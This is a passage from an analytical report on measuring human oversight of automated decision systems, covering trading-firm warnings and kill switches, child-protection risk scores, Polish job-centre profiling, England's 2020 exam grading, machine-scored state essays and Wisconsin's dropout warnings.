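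A low share of wrong dismissals can be misleading when few warnings concern real mistakes. Suppose traders receive 1,000 warnings in a month, of which 5 concern real mistakes. They dismiss 990 warnings, including 2 of those 5. Only 0.2% of the dismissals were wrong, but the traders missed 40% of the mistakes. A firm therefore also needs to know the share of mistakes that traders catch, which is 60% here.

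The result also depends on whether the firm counts warnings or decisions. Citigroup's trader dismissed 646 warnings with one click, which could count as 646 wrong dismissals or as one. Counting decisions is better for judging the trader, who made only one choice at that point. Neither count reflects the size of the mistake, so a firm should also record the value of the orders that traders wrongly let through.

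Firms can reduce needless warnings by raising the thresholds, though this could also remove useful ones. In the illustration, suppose a new threshold eliminates 900 needless warnings and changes nothing else. Traders would then dismiss 90 warnings, including the same 2 real mistakes. The share of dismissals that were wrong would rise from 0.2% to 2.2%, while the traders' catch rate would stay at 60%.

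### Measuring time and value

The time from a fault to a stop is the time until someone notices the fault plus the time from then until trading stops. In a third incident, in May 2021, a software fault at Citigroup sent about 600 orders a second to an exchange, 1,066,493 in total. At that rate, the fault lasted about 30 minutes. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had cancelled the orders by 14:45.

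| | Knight, August 2012 | Citigroup, May 2021 | Citigroup, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Senior staff | The exchange | The trader |
| Time to notice | Very short | About 12 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Time from noticing to stopping | Up to 45 minutes | About 18 minutes | About 3½ minutes |
| Activity before the stop | 397 million shares traded | 1.07 million orders sent | $1.4 billion of shares sold |

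Better alerts would have helped most in Citigroup's 2022 case, because the trader acted quickly after noticing the problem. Knight's staff saw the positions early, so they needed a stop control and permission to use it more than they needed better alerts. In the 2021 case, Citigroup's own monitoring raised no alert because the fault had disabled the control that should have triggered one, so a firm that measured only responses to its alerts would have missed the incident.

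The comparison is rough because "noticing" can mean anything from seeing an odd number to knowing which system produced it. The nuclear industry has a similar problem when it estimates how much time operators need. Trading firms at least have records accurate to the second, and they can decide in advance which event to start timing from.

The value traded before the stop measures the effect of a delay. In the 2022 incident, Citigroup sold an average of about $100 million of shares per minute, so cancelling five minutes earlier might have prevented about $500 million of sales. The true figure could be higher or lower because automatic controls were suspending orders throughout.

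However, value traded depends as much on the software as on the people. A trader who takes 14 minutes to cancel a slow algorithm can look better than one who takes two minutes to cancel a fast one. Value traded helps a firm decide how quickly it needs to be able to stop a system, while the two times show whether its staff can do it.

### What the rules require

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar market. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also reject orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or duplication of other orders. A warning that a trader can dismiss doesn't reject the order, so it is unlikely to satisfy these requirements by itself.

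SEC staff say in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may rely on manual checks only if people handle the order without any electronic system until the trade is complete. Otherwise, pre-trade checks must be automated. The staff also say that brokers should be prepared to show why they chose a credit or capital limit and how they monitor whether it remains appropriate.

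The rule requires a review at least once a year to ensure that the controls and supervisory procedures are effective overall, and the chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's first review did little more than list the existing controls and confirm that they worked as intended. Staff disagreed about whether some later reviews had to evaluate the controls or just confirm that they existed. The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

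The European Union's standard is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. It requires firms to set out methods for developing and testing a trading algorithm before they use it or substantially change it. Each year they must assess themselves and write a validation report, which senior managers have to approve. Firms must also correct any deficiencies identified in the report and run stress tests of their systems and controls.

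According to the FCA's summary, the wider EU rules also require firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all untraded orders, pre-trade limits on price and size, and real-time monitoring. Firms must employ enough suitably trained staff, and their compliance officers must be in contact with the people who can cancel orders.

Rule 15c3-5 does not require firms to measure how well people use these controls, and the FCA's summary of the EU rules mentions no such requirement. A firm doesn't have to report how often traders dismiss correct warnings or how long its staff take to stop a faulty system. It could include both in its annual review, since a control that people routinely misuse is not very effective. But it could also describe a kill switch and confirm that it works without finding out whether the person on duty would use it in time.

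Regulators can still penalise poor use of controls after an incident. The FCA fined Citigroup partly for failing to reconsider a pop-up that traders could dismiss unread, and for failing to respond to alerts on the day of the incident. These findings rest on general duties of care and effective control, so they don't set an acceptable rate of wrong dismissals or an acceptable stopping time for other firms.

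Citigroup's tests would not have answered those questions either. The PRA found that the firm tested controls within each system separately and never followed a faulty order from entry to the market. A fuller test would follow such an order with ordinary staff on duty, including those who cover for absent colleagues, and record when someone noticed it and when trading stopped.

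## Child-protection screening and other agency decisions

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a child-protection agency decides whether to investigate. If it doesn't, it may never learn what was happening in the home. A trading firm can check a dismissed warning by comparing the order with what the client asked for, but the agency has nothing similar to check against.

Two studies partly avoid this problem. In Pennsylvania, a software fault displayed wrong risk scores for some families, so researchers could compare how staff reacted to wrong and correct scores. In Colorado, researchers let staff see the scores of some families, chosen at random, and then tracked the children's hospital visits.

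### From a phone call to an investigation

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk score for its child-protection hotline in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how workers there use it. A worker takes the call and can look up the county's records on the family, such as earlier reports and criminal history. The worker also sees a score from 1 to 20, then decides whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out").

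The score comes from two statistical models. For each child in the report, one model estimates the chance of another report and the other estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home. The software converts each estimate to a scale of 1 to 20 and displays the highest number among all the children.

If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker can still screen the report out if a supervisor approves. Doing so is an override, because the label recommends an investigation. Other reports carry a score but no recommendation, so a worker who screens out a report with a removal score of 16 hasn't overridden anything, although she may have disagreed with the score.

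Regulations require the county to investigate some allegations, such as sexual abuse, whatever the score. The researchers excluded these reports, along with those that had no score or concerned families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

### When the displayed score was wrong

The fault made the software read some items in a family's records as zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The researchers later recalculated the scores. Most of the displayed scores had been right or nearly right, but some reports had carried the "mandatory" label by mistake and others were missing it.

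| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers, with their supervisors' approval, overrode 34% of all the labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. Since the 34% includes the mistaken labels, workers must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones, so the two override rates differed by at least nine percentage points.

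Screeners still investigated most of the cases with a mistaken label. The allegation may have justified an investigation even if the family's history didn't, so 43% isn't a catch rate.

Workers reacted more clearly to scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated those that should have scored higher about twice as often as the rest. The two rates would have been the same if workers had relied only on the displayed score, so they must have used other information, probably including the county's records, which still contained the family's true history. For scores that were too high, the researchers saw a similarly clear pattern only at the top of the scale.

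The comparison proves that workers did not follow the displayed score blindly, but not that they were right about the children, because it treats a score as wrong if it differs from what the model would have produced with the correct data. Suppose the displayed score for removal is 19, the corrected score is 10, and the worker screens the report out. The study counts this as a good override even if the child was in danger. A worker who never looked at the score but weighed the same records much as the model does would also do well on this test.

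Workers don't seem to have ignored the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the label under corrected scores. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But they investigated these high-risk cases at about the same rate whatever score the screen displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The label can't explain why the investigation rate rose for cases that didn't carry it. Workers may have started reading the records more carefully, or something else may have changed around then.

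Some scores also differed because the records had changed since the call, for instance when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator. If some of these changes came from investigations, the decision to investigate may have affected the corrected score, rather than the other way round. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

The study's closest evidence on how the children fared is whether the county opened a case to provide services after an investigation. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, it did so in more than half of those where the score was too low and in 15% of the others. This suggests that workers had picked out families with more serious problems. But the county decided both whether to investigate and whether to provide services, possibly using the same records, and it made the second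 decision only for families it had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues had no data on whether children were later hurt, so they couldn't tell whether the children whom workers screened out were safe.

### Hiding the score at random

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) obtained hospital records for both investigated and uninvestigated children. They ran an experiment in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. Each team must decide unanimously, and the teams investigate about 30% of the children.

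The county's score also runs from 1 to 20. It predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, from less than 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20. The model relies mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and doesn't use the new allegation, so the team always has information that the model lacks. The tool makes no recommendation, and teams could choose not to consult it.

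From November 2020 to March 2022, software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when someone first reported it, and kept it in that group for any later reports. Teams could see the scores for one group but not for the control group. The analysis covers 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score for at least 73% of the children whose scores they could see.

A programming error changed the assignment of some households during the trial, so the researchers dropped 238 children. The remaining children in the two groups were similar in their earlier hospital visits, family history and other characteristics.

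Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the report.

| Kind of visit | Visits per child, control group | Change when teams saw the score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
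| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six measures fell, but none of the declines was statistically significant at the 5% level. A single harm index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than those who didn't.

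The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not this way of combining them. Other ways gave *p*-values from 0.045 to 0.10. Access to the score did not detectably change the number of further reports or removals to foster care, although the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals. The results make a benefit likely, but a second trial could easily find a much smaller one.

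The evidence on disparities is weaker. In the control group, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families had higher harm scores than other children. Black children did too, but the estimate of that gap was imprecise. When teams saw the score, the estimated gaps shrank by 55% to 82%, but none of these changes is statistically significant.

The main regression estimates that, among control-group children with below-median scores, teams were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. When teams saw the score, the gap was about 2 points. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, and the reduction was not statistically significant in the preregistered version of the analysis.

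### No extra investigations for high scores

Teams that saw the scores investigated children at about the same rate across the range of scores, as did the control-group teams. They did not investigate more high-scoring children, and the total number of investigations didn't change.

This may be partly because the allegation often matters more than the family's history, and because the law sometimes requires or rules out an investigation regardless of the score. The agency had also investigated 30% of the top-scoring children in the previous year, so another visit might have added little for them.

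An override rate would have missed the tool's effect. Suppose a rule called for investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, and teams also investigated 30%, but their choices were statistically unrelated to the score. They would agree with the rule in 58% of cases (9% investigated under both and 49% under neither) and override it in 42%. The override rate would be the same whether or not teams saw the score, even if seeing it helped them choose better.

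Grimon and Mills tested whether teams chose better with the score by comparing the children screened out in the two groups. Random assignment made the groups equally at risk on average, and the agency didn't investigate any of the screened-out children after the first report, so a difference in their later harm should reflect which children the teams screened out. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had seen the score, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Among the children who were investigated, investigators found injuries on 6% in the control group and about 11% in the group whose teams had access to the score. Those teams seem to have identified more of the children in danger, though not by selecting children with high scores.

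Teams that saw the score mentioned siblings and custody more often in their discussion notes, and used words such as "new" and "prior" more often. The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped because it summed up the family's history, which left teams more time to consider what had changed. But they can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have reminded teams to think about the family's history.

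### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The experiment measures what the algorithm adds to people's decisions, not what people add to the algorithm's. Legal requirements prevented the researchers from letting the score alone decide any cases, so they used the control group to estimate what would have happened:

1. Rank the children by score and mark the top 30% for investigation, the same share that teams investigated.
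2. Sort the children into four groups, according to whether the team investigated and whether the algorithm would have.
3. If the team and the algorithm agree, use the harm that the child actually suffered.
4. If only the team investigated, assume that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, and again use the actual harm.
5. If only the algorithm would have investigated, subtract an assumed benefit from the actual harm, but don't let the result fall below the level for a child with no relevant hospital visits. Repeat this for a range of assumed benefits.
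6. Average the results and compare them with the children whose scores teams could see.

The following example uses invented numbers for 1,000 children and assumes that an investigation prevents one hospital visit for any child who would otherwise have at least one.

| Who would investigate | Children | Actual visits | Estimated visits, algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Team only | 210 | 130 | 130 |
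| Algorithm only | 210 | 150 | 90 |
| Neither | 490 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 540 |

In the third row, 60 of the 210 children had at least one visit, so the estimate falls by 60. The algorithm appears to do better than the teams only because step 4 counts the benefit of the investigations it would add but leaves out any harm from dropping others. If the teams' 210 extra investigations had also prevented 60 visits, dropping them would bring the total back to 600.

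The estimate therefore can't show that the algorithm is better than unaided teams, because the assumptions guarantee that the algorithm does at least as well. It is more useful as a high bar for teams that have the score. Teams that match this generous estimate would probably do better than the algorithm would in practice. The estimate isn't quite the best possible case for the algorithm, because investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, and some children might have been better off without the ones that step 4 removes.

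In the actual data, children whose teams saw the score suffered less harm than estimated for the algorithm alone, provided that an investigation reduces harm by less than one standard deviation. The difference is not statistically significant. If the reduction is larger, the two are about equal, but so large a reduction is unlikely because it would be more than twice the gap between foster children and others. Grimon and Mills write in their abstract that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation. For children's health, their data support the weaker claim that the combination did at least about as well as a generous estimate of the algorithm alone.

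They also asked whether teams should have relied slightly more on the score, for example by investigating every child who scored 20. Among children with this score whom teams screened out, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only about 0.1 above when teams saw the score. Teams in the control group had missed some children in serious danger, so a rule like Allegheny County's "mandatory" label might have helped there. It could have helped much less when teams saw the score. The difference between the two figures is based on few children and has a *p*-value of 0.07.

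Estimating whom the algorithm would select for investigation requires only the first two steps, and so fewer assumptions. The algorithm alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams did, with no sign that it would have reduced harm to them more than teams that had the score did. The gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all smaller for teams that had the score than they would have been under the algorithm alone, although some of the estimates are imprecise.

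All of this applies to an algorithm that doesn't use any information about the allegation. A model that used the caller's account might do much better alone, which would leave teams less to add.

### Acceptance rates from other agencies

Most agencies have no experiment or software fault to learn from, only a record of how often staff accepted the system's output. Polish job centres are an extreme case. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, they used an automated system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2% were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The third profile was for people with serious difficulties, such as disability or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

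The system calculated the profile from 24 items of data, and a clerk could accept or refuse the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early statistics indicated clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. They rarely did so mainly because they lacked time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the government had promoted the system as "objective", in contrast to officials' "subjective" assessments, so a clerk who disagreed with it was relying on the kind of judgement it was meant to replace.

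The override rate sets an upper limit on how many results clerks could have corrected by overriding the system. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, for example, clerks who overrode 1% of profiles corrected at most a tenth of the errors. An override rate doesn't show how often the system or the clerks were right.

It also doesn't show that staff approved of the system. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The government decided to abolish it after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system used.

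Clerks may have had more influence than the 1% suggests, because they also entered the data. When someone described their main obstacle to finding work, for instance, the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options, and that choice affected the score. AlgorithmWatch reports that offices differed greatly in how they used the system and sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. If a clerk adjusted a decision by choosing a different option, the change wouldn't count as an override.

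Ratings of future violence are harder to check. Catalan prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend or become violent, and Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. Even if staff accepted nearly all of either tool's ratings, this wouldn't show that the ratings were right, because acting on them can change what happens. If police protect a woman rated at high risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been too high or the protection may have worked. Similarly, a prison that refuses a prisoner leave can't observe what he would have done on leave, just as a bank that refuses a loan can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

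An agency would also have to count raised and lowered ratings separately, as with low-side and high-side overrides in lending. A police officer who raises a rating may use up resources that another woman needs, while one who lowers it may leave a woman in danger without protection.

### Can people do what the policies expect?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He compared 41 oversight policies, including laws and guidelines, with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Most of this research, he writes, shows that people accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. For example, judges in several parts of the United States often override recommendations to release defendants, and tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants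 with the same risk score.

He also thinks the task is badly conceived. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. He doubts the usual remedies help much. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can lead people to trust a recommendation even when it's wrong.

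Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed algorithms look safe and shift the blame for their errors to junior staff. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and the companies behind the software blamed its users. Green places more of the responsibility on the people who chose the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

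The Allegheny County study is evidence against the strongest form of the first objection, since workers there responded differently to wrong and correct scores in real cases. Green acknowledges this in a single clause, then cites other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The study deserved more attention, but its conditions were unusually favourable. The software had lost information that workers could still look up, and the workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed. They might do much worse when a model has all the right data and still makes a bad prediction, or if they had only ever worked with the score.

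The Colorado experiment challenges a different part of his argument. Green writes that if an algorithm leaves out something essential to a decision, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm, because people can't reliably balance the algorithm's advice against other factors. The Colorado score left out the allegation, which is clearly essential, and the county never added it. Yet the children appear to have done better when teams could see the score. The teams combined the algorithm's summary of the past with information about the present that only they had, rather than checking its predictions, which is the task Green considers hopeless.

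The Dane County trial, published after Green's article, also counts against a general rule that people make an algorithm's decisions worse, because the judge made fewer errors than the tool would have made alone. Green's account fits the Polish job centres much better. Clerks there formally had the final say, but they had too little time and were too afraid of their supervisors to use it.

Green's second objection doesn't depend on how well people perform, so none of these cases refutes it. Even good oversight could let an agency's leaders blame a caseworker for a system the leaders chose. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should publish evidence that it improves decisions and that any human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. The Colorado trial is the kind of evidence he has in mind, but it ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children, and its main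 result was only just statistically significant. A small agency couldn't run such a trial alone, so it would have to rely on results from places with different staff, families and laws.

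## Schools: grading by algorithm, machine-scored essays and dropout warnings

Caseworkers who disagree with a risk score can usually act on their own judgement, but teachers often can't overrule a grade, because exam boards and state agencies run the grading systems. Some teachers give their opinion before the system assigns a grade, and others can only complain afterwards. Dropout warnings leave the decision to school staff, but it is hard to find out what they did.

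### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams, including the A levels that universities use to select students, because of the coronavirus. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, describes the replacement. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students.

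The teachers' grades were generally optimistic. They would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, which would have been unfair to students at the stricter ones.

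Ofqual therefore used a model to predict how many of each grade a school's students would have earned in each subject. It based the prediction on the school's earlier results, adjusted for differences in past attainment between that year's students and those of previous years. The teachers' ranking then determined who got which grade.

Suppose a school has 20 students in a subject.

| Grade | Number teachers propose | Number the model predicts |
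|---|---|---|
| A* | 3 | 1 |
| A | 6 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

The student ranked first keeps her A*, but the second and third drop to an A. In all, 12 of the 20 students get one grade lower than their teachers proposed.

Ofqual reported in its summary that 96.4% of the calculated grades were the same as the teachers' grade or within one grade of it. This figure is a poor measure of how many students lost out, because it would be 100% in the invented class, where the model lowered 60% of the grades.

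The national results can be used to estimate a rough minimum for the share of grades the model lowered. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019. If the share at B or above rose by the same amount, it reached 53.5%, compared with the 65% that teachers had proposed. The model would then have moved at least 11 in every 100 grades from B or above to C or below. The total share lowered would be higher, because this estimate leaves out changes such as A* to A or C to D.

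The model gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both current and past students. Ofqual did this because no statistical model can reliably predict the grades of so few students, not because their teachers were better judges. The teachers' grades were optimistic, so results in some A-level subjects with many small classes were much higher than usual.

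### How much authority the teachers had

For larger groups, teachers' rankings determined which students got any A* grades the model allocated, but the grades teachers proposed did not determine the results. Like the Polish clerks who entered data about unemployed people, teachers influenced the result through their input but had little power to change the output.

The decision to award teachers' grades instead of calculated grades was made on 17 August 2020, four days after the A-level results came out, according to a note in Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Students then received the higher of the two grades, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

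The share of final grades that match teachers' proposals is an imperfect measure of the teachers' authority, because a match doesn't show that their judgement determined the grade. Suppose all the students are in large groups, and the model lowers 30 of 100 proposed grades, raises 5 and leaves 65 unchanged. The match rate would be 65%, but this wouldn't show how many grades the teachers determined.

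| | Before the reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade matches the teachers' proposal | 65 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Teachers' proposal prevails where the two differ | 0 of 35 | 30 of 35 |

The second row measures teachers' authority better than the first, which makes them look fairly powerful before the reversal only because the model happened to agree with them. The second row rises from 0% to 86% in the illustration. Even after the reversal, a teacher's proposal can raise a student's grade above the model's result but can't lower it.

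The teachers gained this authority without doing anything differently. They had submitted their grades in June, expecting the exam boards to adjust them. If they had known these grades could become final, some might have been stricter and others more generous.

Nobody can say whether the reversal made the grades more accurate, because the students never took the exams. Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data, leaving out schools with fewer than ten students in a subject. For 51 of 55 A levels, it predicted more than 90% of students' grades to within one grade. This standard is loose, because a student who needs a B to get into university could receive a C and still be counted as within one grade.

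The final grades were probably too generous on average. The teachers' proposals were already optimistic, and choosing the higher of two imperfect estimates raises grades even if neither estimate is biased. But the reversal may have corrected serious errors for individuals, such as an unusually strong student at a school with weak past results.

### Review built into scoring: Texas

Texas involves people more systematically in scoring its state tests, known as STAAR, which include essays and shorter written answers. A computer program first scores every English-language answer, and people then rescore some of them. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

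Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains how the program selects answers for human scoring on the reading and writing tests:

- It picks about 10% at random, to check how well people and the program agree.
- It sends answers with certain unusual features, such as vocabulary it hasn't seen before.
- It sends answers for which its confidence in its own score is in the lowest tenth.

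If a person scores an answer, that score is final. In spring 2024, people scored 28.2% of about 9.7 million answers. Some answers never reach a person; an essay of fewer than nine words, for example, automatically gets zero.

The human scorers don't see the program's score, so if the two scores match, the person has reached that score independently. In an ordinary override log, by contrast, an acceptance may only reflect automation bias.

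The program and human scorers agreed so closely on answers with unfamiliar vocabulary that the agency's report suggested those answers might no longer need human scoring. The program did poorly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests it was sending the right ones for review.

People determined 28.2% of the scores but changed a smaller share, because they often gave the same score as the program. A changed score may not be a corrected error, since two trained people may disagree about an essay. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the program must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other.

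Suppose two people give the same score to 75% of essays, and the program also matches a person on 75%. People would change a quarter of the program's scores in the random sample, but they would change just as many of another person's scores, so the changes wouldn't show that the program was worse than a human scorer.

A student's own teacher has no authority over the score. The state's scorers have full authority, but only over the answers they receive.

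### Correction after a complaint

A parent or school district that doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. The district pays a fee, which the state waives if the score changes. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that the Dallas school district requested thousands of rescores and that about a third of the scores went up.

The district chose which tests to send, so we can't conclude that a third of all scores in Dallas were too low. The fee gives districts a reason to choose the tests whose scores are most likely to change, and teachers can also use what they know about a student. A zero for someone who usually writes well is an obvious choice, since rescoring can't lower it.

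Suppose a district has 100,000 scored essays, requests rescores for 3,000 of them, and 1,000 go up. At least 1% of all the essays were then scored too low. The true share would be close to 1% if the district had found nearly every such essay, but the best estimate would be 33% if it had picked the 3,000 at random. Where the true share falls in that range can't be determined from the rescores alone.

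Chance would also produce some increases. Any scorer, human or machine, gives some essays a lower score than most others would. Teachers are more likely to question those scores, and a second scorer will tend to raise them. To find out how much of the Dallas result was due to the program, the state could have people rescore a similar selection of essays that were first scored by other people.

The random 10% in the built-in review is much better than complaints for estimating how often the program and people disagree, because it includes essays that nobody would complain about, such as those with scores that are too high. But it corrects errors only in the essays selected. An adult can complain about any of the others, but has to notice the problem and be willing to pursue it.

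### Massachusetts: a mistake a teacher noticed

Massachusetts also uses both kinds of checking for its state tests, the MCAS. According to the state education department's page *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, a computer gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and people check 10% of them. In grade 10, a person and a computer each score every essay.

In the summer of 2025 the department learned that a technical fault had produced wrong scores. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, puts the department's count at about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or fewer than 1 in 500. The affected essays came from 145 districts. The report describes this as one or two students per district, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

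In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't fit the students' essays. The state allows a period for reporting such discrepancies, and the teacher told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent in Lowell, told Boston.com that one essay's score appeared to be off by one point and another's by two. A third essay had received zero out of seven, and she rescored it as a six. The department said the issue was resolved in early August.

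The routine human checks should have included some of the faulty scores. If scorers checked a random 10% of all the essays, they would have read about 140 of the 1,400 with faulty scores. But 140 errors would be hard to see in an overall agreement rate. Suppose people and the computer normally give different scores to 20% of essays. That would be 15,000 differences among 75,000 checked essays, and the fault would raise the disagreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

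A check for large differences would have been more likely to work, because a zero that should be a six is easy to notice. The Lowell teacher could see the error in a single essay, but someone watching the overall agreement rate would not.

The case also shows why counting the scores changed at a teacher's request can understate the teacher's effect. Lowell's complaint concerned three essays, but if it helped lead the department to the fault, the teacher contributed to correcting hundreds of scores in other districts. Fixing the system can matter more than changing individual results, as when a bank adds a loan officer's information to its credit model.

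### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012, Wisconsin gave schools a yearly prediction of each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about students and their schools, including test scores, family income and school size. It labelled each student low, moderate or high risk. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first but did not require it.

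*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the warnings raised graduation rates. The predictions did sort students by risk. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and under 70% of those at high risk.

But a good prediction doesn't show that anyone used it, and comparing the three groups can't show whether the warnings helped, because the high-risk students would have done worse anyway. The researchers instead compared students just on either side of the threshold for the high-risk label, which for most students was a predicted graduation chance of about 75.5%. A student at 75.4% is almost the same as one at 75.6%, but only the first gets the label. If the label leads to useful help, students just below the threshold should graduate at a higher rate than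 those just above it.

The comparison included 1,888 students within about one percentage point of the threshold, all in districts that looked at the system at least once a year. A high-risk label, compared with a moderate one, raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). For a moderate label compared with a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

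The labels may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect. Perdomo and colleagues point out that five points is about the difference in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. An effect that large from a change of label alone would be surprising. If the true effect were 4.8 points, a study would need about four times as many students near the threshold to have a good chance of detecting it.

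The label could also harm students. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former student who thought her schools probably considered her high risk. She objected that the system labelled children instead of giving them a chance. Staff who expect less of a student because of a label could lower her chance of graduating, and the study's interval includes a small fall.

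### Why a warning may change nothing

About two thirds of Wisconsin's districts logged in to the dropout warning system each year. A login shows that someone opened the system, but not that a counsellor read a particular student's warning or acted on it. Staff could download every student's score in one visit, so the number of visits is a poor measure of use.

A high-risk label identifies a student without specifying a remedy, whereas a collision warning specifies whether a pilot should climb or descend. The student might need tutoring, transport to school or help with a problem at home. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and collected no systematic data on what they did. As a result, nobody can calculate a compliance rate for these warnings.

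Staff may also already know who needs help. Perdomo and colleagues built a second model that used only information about schools and districts. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time in the group chosen with individual information, compared with 68% in the group chosen without it. At the five Wisconsin high schools where only about 70% of students graduate, a counsellor can probably tell without an algorithm that many students are struggling.

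Even a counsellor who learns something new may have no time or money to act on it, or may offer help that doesn't work. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding measures that reliably change students' lives, not identifying the students.

The weak result may have a more favourable explanation. Schools could see the scores as well as the labels. If counsellors used the scores, they might have given the same help to students at 75.4% and 75.6%. The threshold comparison would then find no effect even if the system had helped both. Another test, which looked for effects beyond the labels, was also inconclusive.

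Randomised trials that compare whole schools avoid this problem. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, about half of which adopted an early-warning system. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence than the others but did no better on other measures, such as suspensions and low grades. They had struggled to implement it. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show the full effect on graduation.

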